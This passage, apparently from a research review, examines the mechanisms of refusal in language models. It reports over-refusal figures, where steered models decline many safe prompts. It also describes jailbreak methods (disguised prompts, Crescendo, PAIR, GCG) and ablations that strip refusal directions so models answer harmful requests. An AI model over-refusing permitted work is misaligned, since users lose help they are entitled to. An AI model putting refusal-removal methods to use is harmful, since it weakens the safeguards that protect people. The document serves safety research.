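If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, a disguised prompt could succeed by weakening either. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised harmful prompts with plain rewrites by another language model. Gemma and Llama each gave harmful replies to 70% of the disguised prompts. Gemma refused 38% of the plain rewrites of these successful prompts, and Llama refused 42%. The team kept only the pairs in which the model complied with the disguised prompt and refused the plain one. The table shows how much lower feature activity was on the disguised version than on the plain version.

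| Model | Refusal features, disguise succeeded | Refusal features, disguise failed | Harm features, disguise succeeded | Harm features, disguise failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In Llama, the successful prompts weakened the refusal features but left most of the harm-feature activity in place. The model seems to have still detected the harmful content but not refused as it usually would. In Gemma, the prompts weakened both groups of features, and the change in harm features came mainly from the formatting tokens. This makes the two groups harder to separate, because some of Gemma's harm features may influence refusal directly.

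The comparison does not show that weaker refusal features caused the harmful replies. The team chose the successful pairs because the model refused one version and answered the other, so the activity of any feature that tracks refusal should differ between them. Llama's refusal features also kept 60% of their activity on prompts that the model answered. Either refusal requires activity above some threshold, or other parts of the model matter too.

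Zhao and colleagues found the same variety in their three models. Some kinds of disguise lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal often stayed high, and another kind sometimes lowered both. When the team fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal hardly changed even though the models began to comply. They report a similar result for the refusal signal, which is harder to reconcile with their account because a signal that remains after the model stops refusing can't determine refusal by itself.

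### Attribution graphs

The experiments so far measure a few features or directions chosen in advance. An attribution graph instead traces a word in the reply back to what produced it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced the method, which relies on a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it is trained to imitate the computations of the small networks inside a model's layers rather than only to reproduce an activation.

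Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They build a graph for one prompt as follows:

1. Replace the outputs of the small networks with the transcoder's features.
2. Add error nodes for everything that the features fail to reproduce, and keep the attention patterns of the original model fixed.
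3. Start from an output token and trace which features raised or lowered its probability, and which earlier features affected those.
4. Remove features and connections that contribute little, and group related features by hand.
5. Suppress a group in the original model to check whether other features and the reply change as the graph predicts.

Claude usually begins refusals with "I", so the team traced what led to that token in its refusal of "How do I make a bomb?" The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those request features, together with features for chat dialogue, activate a cluster of features for harmful requests and refusals, which raises the probability of "I".

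In a second example, Claude has to infer the harm. It will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or ammonia alone, but declines to write one for using them together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Harm features again lead to features for harmful requests and then to refusal.

A request's topic alone is usually not enough to cause a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues studied a disguised version of the bomb request that Claude began to answer before refusing. When Claude first wrote the word "bomb", features for bombs were active, but bomb-making features were not, and features for harmful requests were weak. When the team activated one of the bomb-making features on that word, Claude could refuse immediately. They also tried activating features that respond to bombs more generally, but refusal never became the most likely outcome at any strength they tested. This may be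 why a list of dangerous words is a poor substitute for harm features.

To look beyond single prompts, the team generated graphs for 200 harmful requests from SorryBench. They found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. These features formed loose groups, which suggests that the mechanism is more complicated than a single direction. The team also found two broader kinds of feature. The first responds to specific harmful concepts, mostly in ordinary documents, and feeds into the second, which responds to many kinds of harmful request in chats.

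Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about separate kinds of harm from its pretraining text, and that later training connects them to general features for harmful requests. They point out that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This supports their explanation only weakly, because the Qwen comparison showed that a dictionary's training text affects whether it learns a refusal feature.

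Refusal can also be a default that other features suppress, but the evidence for this comes from questions that Claude lacks the knowledge to answer. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate "can't answer" features, and features for known answers suppress them. The graphs do not show this arrangement for harmful requests, where harm features promote refusal.

### Components that write the refusal direction

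Graphs of this kind hold attention fixed, even though attention has to carry information from "bomb" to the later tokens. An early study, *Refusal mechanisms: initial experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat*, examined attention directly and identified six attention heads (separate units within the attention steps) that contribute a refusal signal on harmful instructions but not on harmless ones. Copying only these heads' outputs from a harmful prompt into a harmless one partly reproduced the refusal.

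Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, extended the question to whole components (a layer's attention step or its small network). For each of four models, they chose the layer where projecting out the refusal direction weakened refusal most. They then projected that direction out of each earlier component's output, and repeatedly dropped from this set the component whose omission made the least difference. They measured the effect by the share of harmful prompts that received harmful replies.

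| Model | Components kept | Share of earlier components | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 48.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11 of 39 | 28.2% | 90.9% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 11 of 29 | 37.9% | 96.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 28.6% | 100.5% |

The last column compares each small set of components with the usual edit to the residual stream at the chosen layer. Siu and colleagues chose the components using one set of prompts and tested them on another. Accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K stayed within three points of the unedited models, so the result probably isn't due to the edits degrading the models' output.

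Editing only the components outside the set produced harmful replies to 1.6% of prompts in Gemma, 3.3% in Phi-4 Mini, 17.8% in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen, so Mistral and Qwen appear to have more backup routes. The search is also approximate. When the team broke ties in a different order, the set changed, although a core of 8 to 12 components remained.

Attention steps made the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction in all four models. Each of the small networks contributed less, and their contributions were spread over more layers. Two in Qwen contributed in the opposite direction. In Mistral and Qwen, one early attention step contributed more than many later ones, even though it came seven to ten layers before the point of measurement. The signal can therefore enter the residual stream early and persist through several more layers.

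The set of components that Siu and colleagues call "sparse" includes up to half of the earlier components. It accounts for only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction, and many small contributions from outside the set make up the rest. The experiment shows where the model writes the direction but does not identify the words or concepts that prompted each component to write it.

### Missing parts of the circuits

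Error nodes can hide the cause of a refusal. Chen and Lindsey (2025, *Circuits Updates*) examined a case where Claude refuses an unusually worded request about making a bomb. The graph contains no features specific to making a bomb. A bomb feature feeds directly into features for harmful requests, but it is even more active on "How do I detect a bomb?", which Claude answers. When they set that feature aside and traced the harmful-request features further back, they reached mostly error nodes.

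The same graph was still useful for prediction. It showed that the word "make" had little influence on the refusal, so changing it to "detect" should make no difference. Claude did refuse the harmless version, replying that it does not give advice about creating explosives, although the request was about detecting them. According to a second graph, the word "creating" came from the bomb concept combined with a tendency to name something that Claude would refuse to help with. In this case at least, the commenter on the hugging experiment was right to distrust stated reasons.

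More generally, attribution graphs show that information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to the first token. Attention can determine whether the model refuses. In the bomb reply that Claude began before refusing, ablating one group of features led to an immediate refusal when Lindsey and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed, but to continued compliance when they let the patterns change. Attention steps are also the largest single contributors to the refusal direction in the component study, so attribution graphs leave out the causes of an important part of the path.

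Graphs also reveal little about inactive features. They can show why Claude produced a word but not why its refusal features stayed inactive. They would also omit dormant backup features like those Prakash and colleagues describe.

Finally, researchers have explained only a few prompts in detail. Lee and colleagues traced three. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, across all the behaviours they studied, and their published examples come from that quarter. Refusals with simple, recognisable causes are probably easier to trace, so the published circuits may make refusal look more orderly than it usually is.

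## What different kinds of refusal share

Chat models often use the same opening words whether they are declining a harmful request, a request that they cannot carry out, an unclear request or a question about their own instructions. Three accounts could explain the resemblance:

- One mechanism: the same features produce every kind of refusal.
- Several mechanisms: each kind of refusal has its own features, and only the replies look alike.
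- A shared output stage: separate features detect harm, missing information or a missing ability, and all of them activate the same later features, which produce the refusal.

### Directions for eleven kinds of prompt

Joad and colleagues compared eleven sets of prompts in Gemma 2 9B. Six sets concern content rules: general safety, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, professional advice, and a second collection of safety concerns. Two require something the model lacks, such as a personal history or the ability to transcribe audio. Two contain prompts that are too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last set comes from XSTest.

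For each set, the team computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. The cosine similarity between two of these directions is typically 0.4 to 0.6, but it ranges from −0.06 to 0.92. The table shows five of the eleven directions.

| | Help with crimes | Unsupported request | Model treated as a person | Incomplete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
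| General safety | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Help with crimes | | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Unsupported request | | | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Model treated as a person | | | | 0.46 |

The directions form two groups. One contains the six content sets and XSTest, and the other contains the four sets of requests that the model can't fulfil as asked. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, because directions from fresh samples of the same category have average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99. Subject matter probably doesn't fully explain them either, because every set draws on many subjects, and the largest of the 18 subjects accounts for 12% of the prompts.

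A similarity of about 0.5 can arise in more than one way. Suppose feature directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. If two kinds of refusal use the same two features, one with weights 3 and 1 and the other with weights 1 and 3, their directions have a similarity of (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 10 = 0.6. If they instead share one feature and each adds one the other lacks, all with equal weights, the similarity is 0.5. The choice of harmless prompts also affects similarity, because ten of the eleven directions subtract harmless prompts from the same pool, and anything unusual about that pool makes all ten more alike.

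Mistaken refusals look more distinct. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for them by subtracting the mean for harmless prompts that the model answered from the mean for harmless prompts that it refused. This direction has a similarity of only about 0.10 to the usual one, which compares refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. It is separate from the XSTest direction, which is labelled "over-refusal" but, according to the appendix, comes from XSTest's unsafe prompts.

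The usual refusal direction also reflects harm, so a fairer comparison uses only harmful prompts and subtracts those the model answered from those it refused. The resulting direction has a similarity of 0.28 to the direction for mistaken refusals. The similarity should be much higher if a single refusal signal dominated both. Estimates of the direction for mistaken refusals are noisier than the others, but they still agree with one another at 0.77, so noise alone can't explain the 0.28.

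### The shared core

For each of the eleven sets, Joad and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by how much more often each was active on refused prompts, and kept the top 1,000. They repeated this at three layers. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared on all eleven lists. The team describes a small core of shared features and a longer tail of features tied to a style or domain, such as legal disclaimers.

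The counts do not fit that description. Only about 1,170 to 1,230 features appeared on at least one list, so the core is around three times as large as the tail. The lists are probably too long to be informative. The team looked at a single token per prompt, where an SAE like this one has roughly 90 active features, so fewer than 1,000 features may have had a positive score. Features with a score of zero would then fill the remaining places, and they would be the same on every list if the ranking always broke ties in the same order.

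The overlaps between pairs of lists support this suspicion. At the middle layer, the directions for help with crimes and for the second safety collection have a similarity of 0.89, but their lists share only 789 features. The directions for help with crimes and for treating the model as a person are less similar, at 0.41, yet their lists share 944.

The ten highest-ranked features are better evidence of a small shared core. Seven features recurred across the datasets, with labels such as harmful content, disinformation, impossible knowledge and questions about the model's body. Others appeared for only one kind of prompt, such as harassment features for hate speech and art-request features for unsupported tasks. However, the labels describe requests, so the recurring features may be triggers that several prompt sets have in common.

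Joad and colleagues also rebuilt the eleven directions from selected features. For each prompt, they added up the decoder directions of the top-ranked features, weighted by activation, and compared the sum with the direction for that prompt's kind of refusal. The average similarities ranged from 0.85 to 0.97, which leaves 6% to 28% of a direction's squared length unexplained even with the best scaling.

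The team concludes that the different directions draw on largely the same features. The result supports only the weaker claim that the features selected for each kind of refusal account for most of that kind's direction. Rebuilding one kind's direction from features selected for another would test sharing directly, and rebuilding it from random active features would show how high the similarity can get by chance.

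### Two ablation results that seem to disagree

Ablation should show whether different refusals depend on the same thing, but Joad and colleagues report results that appear contradictory. In one test, with a single safety direction projected out, Gemma refused 0% to 15% of requests in the content sets and 34% to 45% in the four sets of unanswerable requests. In another, projecting out the direction from the general safety set stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, while projecting out a direction described as a mixture of all eleven sets stopped 81.1%.

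The two tests used different directions, which explains most of the discrepancy, according to the appendices. The paper describes the direction in the first test only as "safety-derived", but one candidate, from a separate selection of 32 refused WildGuard prompts, behaves similarly. The table shows the percentage of refusals that each direction stopped. "Content" combines the six content sets with XSTest, and "task" combines the four sets of unanswerable requests.

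| Direction | Gemma, content | Gemma, task | Llama, content | Llama, task | Qwen, content | Qwen, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety set | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 24.4 | 7.6 | 23.0 |
| Separate WildGuard selection | 95.7 | 25.0 | 64.5 | 53.3 | 92.4 | 75.7 |
| Mixture of all sets, average of five samples | 57.4 | 16.2 | 30.0 | 52.4 | 36.7 | 31.4 |
| Filtered mixture, average of five samples | 96.2 | 35.0 | 72.7 | 52.2 | 56.6 | 40.3 |

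The main text also mislabels the mixed direction. The figures it gives for Gemma and Llama match the best sample of the filtered mixture, and the figure for Qwen matches the WildGuard selection, which is not a mixture. The plain mixture stopped only 35% to 46% of refusals on average, depending on the model.

Mixing kinds of refusal therefore does not explain why a direction transfers well, and these results are weak evidence for a shared core. The choice of harmless prompts may matter more, since the WildGuard selection and both mixtures subtract the same 32, whereas the single-set directions subtract others.

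Adding any of the eleven directions strongly enough makes Gemma refuse nearly everything, but removing one has little effect. A partial match between the added direction and the one the model uses could explain both results. Suppose that later layers respond to a direction m, and the researcher's direction v has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to it. Adding αv adds 0.5α along m, so a larger α makes up for the poor match. Projecting v out of an activation that points along m leaves 1 − 0.5² = 75% of it along m, and projection has no coefficient to increase. Similar results from adding two directions are therefore poor evidence that the model uses both.

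In Gemma, the two most effective directions stopped about 96% of content refusals but only 25% to 35% of task refusals, so task refusals seem to depend on something beyond these directions. The gap is smaller in Qwen and Llama. The Llama figures are also less certain, because the paper describes that model's test prompts in two different ways.

### Harmful requests and the model's own instructions

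A direction can mix many features, so a more specific test is to ablate the features for one kind of refusal and measure the effect on another. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, ran this test on Gemma 2 9B using harmful requests and questions about the model's own instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?" For each kind, they selected the 250 SAE features whose activation differed most from their activation on ordinary factual questions.

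Without edits, Gemma refused every harmful request and every question about its instructions. After the features for harmful requests were ablated, it refused 55% of those requests but still refused 100% of the questions about its instructions. After the features for instruction questions were ablated, it refused 35% of those questions but still refused 95% of harmful requests. A single mechanism for all refusals would not produce this pattern.

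These rates come from matching phrases. A language-model judge that separated refusals from deflections, such as changing the subject, found smaller effects.

| Prompts | Features ablated | Refusal by phrase matching | Refusal by judge | Deflection by judge | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful | For harmful requests | 55% | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Own instructions | None | 100% | 65% | 35% | 0% |
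| Own instructions | For instruction questions | 35% | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The judge assessed 20 prompts of each kind, so a single prompt changes a rate by five percentage points. The team had selected the features using only ten prompts of each kind. For instruction questions, most of the lost refusals became deflections. Compliance scores for these replies rose by only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 5, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Higher scores may not have been possible, because Gemma probably had no hidden instructions to disclose. One unedited reply contained a denial that it had any.

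Ablating 250 random features changed nothing, but this is a weak control because probably few of them were active. The result does show that passing activations through the SAE did not by itself reduce refusals.

Khindkar and Povarova repeated the ablations at an earlier and a later layer to test whether the two kinds of refusal share a final stage. At the later layer, ablating the features for harmful requests also raised compliance on instruction questions by 0.65 on the same scale. They favour two separate circuits because the two sets of features act at different depths. However, a shared output stage would produce this late overlap, and the top features at that layer are labelled as relating to apologies and warnings. The evidence for either reading is thin, since the interval for the overlap runs from 0.05 to 1.35 and the experiment sampled only three of 42 layers.

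### Features for refusal wording

Some features may affect how a model refuses without determining whether it refuses. When Khindkar and Povarova clamped the features for harmful requests on 50 ordinary questions, Gemma refused eight of them, typically on safety grounds. It called learning Spanish "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Clamping the features for instruction questions produced seven refusals, and in these Gemma tended to explain that it was a language model. Clamping random features produced no refusals in 150 attempts.

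They then added the difference-in-means direction for harmful requests while Gemma read ten questions about its instructions. Gemma still refused most of them, but safety wording rose from an average of 2.55 to 10.37 matches per 100 tokens. Random directions gave between 1.13 and 2.16. One prompt accounted for much of the original 2.55, so the median is a better measure, and it rose from 1.02 to 11.32. The list of safety wording includes "I cannot provide", so part of the increase is a shift towards stock refusal phrases.

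The reverse edit had a much smaller effect. Adding the direction for instruction questions to ten harmful requests raised the frequency of wording about being a language model from 0.21 to 2.75 matches per 100 tokens. A smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, showed a similar imbalance. The direction for harmful requests seems to carry much of its own refusal wording, more than the direction for instruction questions does.

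Joad and colleagues found that refusals were worded differently across all eleven of their directions. When they added the direction for incomplete requests, Gemma replied to a question about how to steal money from an old lady that it couldn't understand the question. On 25 harmful prompts, the direction for treating the model as a person always made Gemma cite its own limits, and the general safety direction always made it cite safety. The pattern was less regular in the other models. Llama and Qwen most often cited safety with the direction for treating the model as a person.

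To test whether these differences come from the subject of the prompts, the team also had a language model rewrite the prompts behind a direction, keeping their subjects but inviting another kind of refusal. The team then rebuilt the direction from the new prompts. When the rewrite turned safety prompts into requests for things the model can't do, adding the new direction raised refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, three gave increases of only four to seven replies, and two had no such effect. The team compared the results with the unedited model, not with the original direction, so some of the smaller increases may come from steering in general.

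### Refusals for lack of knowledge

A model may also decline because it doesn't know the answer. To compare these refusals with safety refusals, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 groups of four closely matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. One group consists of requests for the phone numbers of a fictional character, a neighbour, the Library of Congress and an apartment building's management office. The model should decline the first two and answer the others.

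The team used these prompts to compute one difference-in-means direction for refusals due to missing knowledge and one for safety refusals. They tested three chat models and versions of those models with extra training in both kinds of refusal. The similarity between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79, measured at the layer with the highest similarity in each model. This is higher than most of the values across the eleven prompt sets, probably in part because of that choice of layer and because the prompts match so closely.

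Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a common direction halfway between the two. This adds nothing to the similarity, because the share follows from it:

share = √((1 + similarity) / 2)

Two directions at right angles would already give 0.71.

Classifiers trained to separate unsafe requests from safe ones also separated unknowable questions from answerable ones, with 80% to 86% accuracy. Those trained on unknowable and answerable questions separated unsafe requests from safe ones with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The team infers that safety refusals rely more on the shared signal. A simpler explanation is that unknowable questions contain an easy cue, such as an unfamiliar name. A classifier that relied on this cue would do well on its own task, as these did, but fail on safety requests, where the cue is absent.

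Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. The two directions grow more alike through the first half of the network, and the part specific to missing knowledge becomes prominent only in the last layers. When the team mapped the final-layer directions to vocabulary, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry", and the difference between the two separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". The late rise in the part specific to missing knowledge may partly reflect larger activations, which tend to grow with depth, because the team did not adjust the measure for activation length.

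The study used no SAE, so it can't show whether the common direction corresponds to shared features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examined features, but only for refusals caused by missing knowledge. Qwen3-1.7B answered 784 factual questions and refused 147, all of them about events after its training data ended. Nearly all the refusals opened with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Three rankings identified the same SAE feature, which favours the word "As".

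Kazei added this feature's decoder direction once, at the end of the prompt, for 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly. The most likely first token became a refusal opening in all 30 cases, but only about a third of the full replies were refusals. The rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening word without changing any activations produced about the same refusal rate. The feature therefore seems to act almost entirely by selecting the first word, so it is a refusal feature only in a weak sense.

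Other features were associated with refusal but did not have this effect. An apology feature was active on 97% of the refusals, but adding its direction never made Qwen open with an apology. Kazei describes several more features for polite or official language but did not test all of them causally. The SAE came from the base model and reproduced only about half of the variance, so it may have missed or split relevant features.

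The opening feature did not identify missing knowledge either, since it was also active on 49% of wrong answers. Qwen seems to attempt an answer by default, whereas the attribution graphs suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default. The same kind of refusal can therefore have different triggers in different models.

Kazei did not test whether the direction for missing knowledge is the same as the one for safety refusals. A feature for the word "As" is unlikely to produce the first word of a safety refusal, which is usually "I" or "Sorry". If the two kinds of refusal share a stage, it probably comes before the features that determine the opening.

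### Telling the three accounts apart

The accounts make different predictions about what happens when researchers select features on one kind of prompt and test them on another.

| Test | One mechanism | Several mechanisms | Shared output stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate early features selected on one kind of prompt | All refusals weaken | Only that kind weakens | Only that kind weakens |
| Ablate late features selected on one kind of prompt | All refusals weaken | Only that kind weakens | All refusals weaken |
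| Ablate one kind's early features while holding the other kind's late features at their unedited values | Refusal mostly survives | Refusal weakens | Refusal mostly survives |

Khindkar and Povarova found selective effects in the middle of the network, which is evidence against a single mechanism, and overlap at the later layer, which weakly suggests a shared stage. Son and colleagues' results suggest an extension of the third account, in which separate triggers lead to a common refusal signal and separate features then supply the reason and the wording. If so, features from the last layers could look specific to one kind of refusal even though the decision to refuse was shared. The second test would then need to cover several late layers, including some before the wording develops.

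Backup features could also mislead these tests, because refusals of another kind may survive an ablation even though they normally use the ablated features.

The measure of success also has to differ between kinds of prompt. After a successful ablation, a model can answer a harmful request, but it can only invent an answer to a question about a fictional person's phone number. When Kazei pushed Qwen away from refusal, most of Qwen's refusals turned into wrong answers. A judge that looks for correct or useful replies would miss this change, while phrase matching would count a change of wording as a loss of refusal. Judging separately whether the model declines, deflects or attempts an answer would make results comparable across kinds of prompt.

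## Strengthening refusal by amplifying a feature

If a feature causes refusal, amplifying it should make a model decline harmful requests that it would otherwise answer. Developers could do this while the model runs, without retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on Phi-3 Mini and measured both refusals and side effects.

### Choosing the feature and the clamp values

The team trained SAEs on the residual stream at six depths and kept the one after layer 6 because its training loss was far lower than the others'. It has 24,576 features and was trained on two billion tokens of text in the model's chat formatting. About 86% of the text samples are web pages, and most of the rest are conversations.

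The team took 52 candidate features from the Molotov cocktail refusal. They tested each one on the WildGuard sample at a clamp value of 12, because replies in early trials mostly began to change above 10. Only 13 candidates raised the refusal of unsafe prompts, four of them by about half a point. The table shows the three strongest and, for contrast, a philosophy feature that the team later used as a control.

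| Feature clamped at 12 | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 5.8% |
| Strongest | 97% | 65% |
| Second strongest | 84% | 18% |
| Third strongest | 71% | 14% |
| Philosophy | 34% | 30% |

The team used the strongest feature for its main experiments, clamping it at 10 as a balanced setting and at 12 for uses where safety comes first. Selecting the feature that makes the model refuse the most unsafe prompts favours one that makes it refuse many safe prompts too. The gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts was 32 points with the strongest feature, 66 with the second-strongest and 52 without steering.

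### Gains and costs in Phi-3 Mini

The next table gives the full results. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the first two columns, is the average of the share of unsafe prompts the model refused and the share of safe prompts it answered, so a model that refused everything would score 50%.

| Setting | WildGuard, unsafe refused | WildGuard, safe refused | Balanced accuracy | XSTest, safe refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
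|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.33% | 6.03% | 76.2% | 21.60% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| Strongest feature at 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 75.0% | 36.40% | 58.62% | 69.98% |
| Strongest feature at 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 63.8% | 45.60% | 35.98% | 35.56% |
| Second feature at 12 | 79.10% | 19.47% | 79.8% | 34.40% | 57.51% | 76.88% |
| Both features at 12 | 98.81% | 90.26% | 54.3% | 69.60% | 25.97% | 8.34% |
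| System prompt | 69.50% | 18.10% | 75.7% | 55.20% | 68.00% | 83.50% |
| Attention steering | 91.60% | 56.40% | 67.6% | 71.50% | 56.30% | 69.10% |

Clamping at 10 raised refusal of unsafe prompts by 32 points and of safe prompts by 35. Going from 10 to 12 was a much worse tradeoff, adding 5 points on unsafe prompts and 28 on safe ones while lowering MMLU by another 23 points and GSM8K by another 34. Only the second feature improved on the unsteered model's balanced accuracy.

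Clamping may itself contribute to the over-refusals. Suppose a feature normally has a value of 3 on unsafe prompts and 0 on safe ones. Clamping it at 12 gives it the same value on both, so later layers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Adding a constant instead would preserve the difference of 3. O'Brien and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

The system prompt instructed the model to avoid harmful content and to keep refusing if users persisted. It barely reduced accuracy, but it caused far more over-refusal on XSTest than steering with the feature at 10. Attention steering, which makes selected attention heads give more weight to that system prompt, had drawbacks similar to those of feature steering. The team did not test the difference-in-means direction, so the results do not show whether steering with an SAE feature works better or worse than steering with that direction.

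### Longer conversations and automated attacks

Single prompts are an easier test than conversations in which a user approaches a harmful request gradually. In the Crescendo attack, another language model starts with harmless questions and works towards a harmful goal over at most ten turns. The team ran about 100 conversations for each of five goals. The attack's average success rate fell from 55.92% to 42.74% with the feature set to 10, and to 32.58% with it set to 12.

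The improvement was uneven. For malware, success fell from 80% to 41% at 10 and hardly changed at 12. For an essay blaming women for historical pay gaps, it rose from 24% to 28% at 10, a difference small enough to be chance. Some of the improvement at 12 may come from general damage to the model, since a model that fails most school math problems may be unable to carry out a complicated harmful request.

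It is unclear how this compares with the system prompt. The main results give an average Crescendo success rate of 29.36% with the system prompt, which would be better than either clamp value. An appendix gives 71.2% for what appears to be the same setup, which would be worse than no defence. The team attributes such differences to the difficulty of using a language model to judge conversations. Because the two figures are so far apart, the smaller differences between methods mean little.

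Two other attacks gave contrasting results. PAIR has a language model rewrite a request repeatedly until the target complies. Its success rate fell from 91.44% to 82.04% with the feature clamped at 6, and reached 10.01% only at 12. GCG appends a string of tokens optimised to make the model comply. Clamping the two strongest features together at just 4 cut its success rate from 53.75% to 13.00%, with MMLU at 65.79% and GSM8K at 84.46%. The GCG result may overstate the benefit of steering, because the attack strings were optimised without it. Such strings can be fragile, so almost any change to the model might have disrupted them, and an attacker could optimise new ones against the steered model.

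### Results in Llama and Qwen

The same procedure produced a better trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B. Clamping the better of two features at 2.5 raised refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 59.81% to 79.97% and of safe ones from 3.07% to 11.85%, which increased balanced accuracy from 78.4% to 84.1%. The MMLU score fell from 67.95% to 59.09% and the GSM8K score from 78.85% to 60.65%. The paper's main results also list a 60.65% refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts, but the appendix lists 8.00%, the same rate as without steering. The higher figure is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the GSM8K score in the same row.

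He and colleagues applied a similar method to Qwen3 in 2026, but they steered in later layers and, instead of clamping, added a multiple of the decoder direction at every token except the first. The table shows the results for the 4B model. The mixed set combines ordinary instructions with harmful ones from several collections.

| Prompts | Unsafe refused, before | Unsafe refused, after | Safe refused, before | Safe refused, after |
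|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 68.5% | 95.0% | 3.2% | 51.6% |
| WildGuard | 40.5% | 54.9% | 4.4% | 30.7% |
| Mixed set | 76.0% | 93.0% | 0.8% | 28.5% |

In all three sets, refusal rose more on safe prompts than on unsafe ones. The 1.7B model did better on the mixed set, where refusal rose by 25 points on unsafe prompts and 10 on safe ones, but on WildGuard both rates rose by 14 points.

Steering with a random feature cut refusals of unsafe prompts from 76.0% to 1.2% on the mixed set in the 4B model. He and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of feature is critical. The edits may also have been strong enough to garble the model's text, which would lower the refusal count because they counted refusals by matching phrases such as apologies. They did not measure accuracy, so the damage done by the chosen feature is unknown.

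In Qwen, refusal of unsafe prompts rose with the strength of the edit, peaked, then collapsed to near zero. In Llama, refusal rates measured by the WildGuard judge stayed high at strengths that ruined accuracy, so the same kind of damage can raise or lower the measured refusal rate depending on how researchers count refusals.

### Damage without refusals

Over-refusal does not appear to explain the lower benchmark scores. A declined question counts as wrong, but O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals and found none. The steered Phi-3 Mini answered the questions, but often incorrectly. On MMLU it chose C far more often than any other letter, although the correct answers are spread about evenly. If the model had answered a quarter of the questions as well as before and written C for the rest, it would have scored about 36%, its actual score with the feature at 12.

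Accuracy also fell in subjects unrelated to safety, from 81% to 27% in world history and from 89% to 41% in marketing. In college mathematics it fell only from 35% to 30%, but it was already close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Amplifying the philosophy feature tested whether the loss of accuracy is specific to refusal features. It made Phi-3 Mini discuss philosophy in reply to unrelated questions. When asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the model brought up Kant's idea of the self. It also credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with the refusal feature, and on some measures it fell more.

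This is good evidence that steering can reduce a model's accuracy without any conflict between safety and ability. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the team chose a feature whose effect was easy to see. The grid search had already clamped about 50 features at 12, and most of them hardly raised refusal. Measuring accuracy for those features would have shown how much damage an average feature does.

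Results from other models fit the same pattern. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) amplified three features associated with reasoning text in Gemma 3 12B. Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% respectively. The third feature did little harm, so the damage depends on which feature is amplified.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) provides the earliest systematic evidence. It examined 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, varying a steering factor from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy held up fairly well for all 29 features between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

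Side effects appeared even inside the safe range. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration more than the immigration feature did. A general knowledge test would not detect these changes, so stable accuracy does not show that an edit has affected only its target. However, features for neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced nine kinds of measured bias with little loss of accuracy.

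### Possible causes

A strong edit can produce unusually large activations that the model never encounters on real text. The limit shared by Anthropic's 29 features suggests that the size of the edit matters regardless of the feature's subject. O'Brien and colleagues also multiplied the refusal feature's existing value. A factor of 100 barely affected the MMLU score, but a factor of 250 cut it to 43.70% and 500 cut it to 1.80%, which means that the model had mostly stopped giving a valid letter. The need for such large factors suggests that the feature's normal values on exam questions are far below 10.

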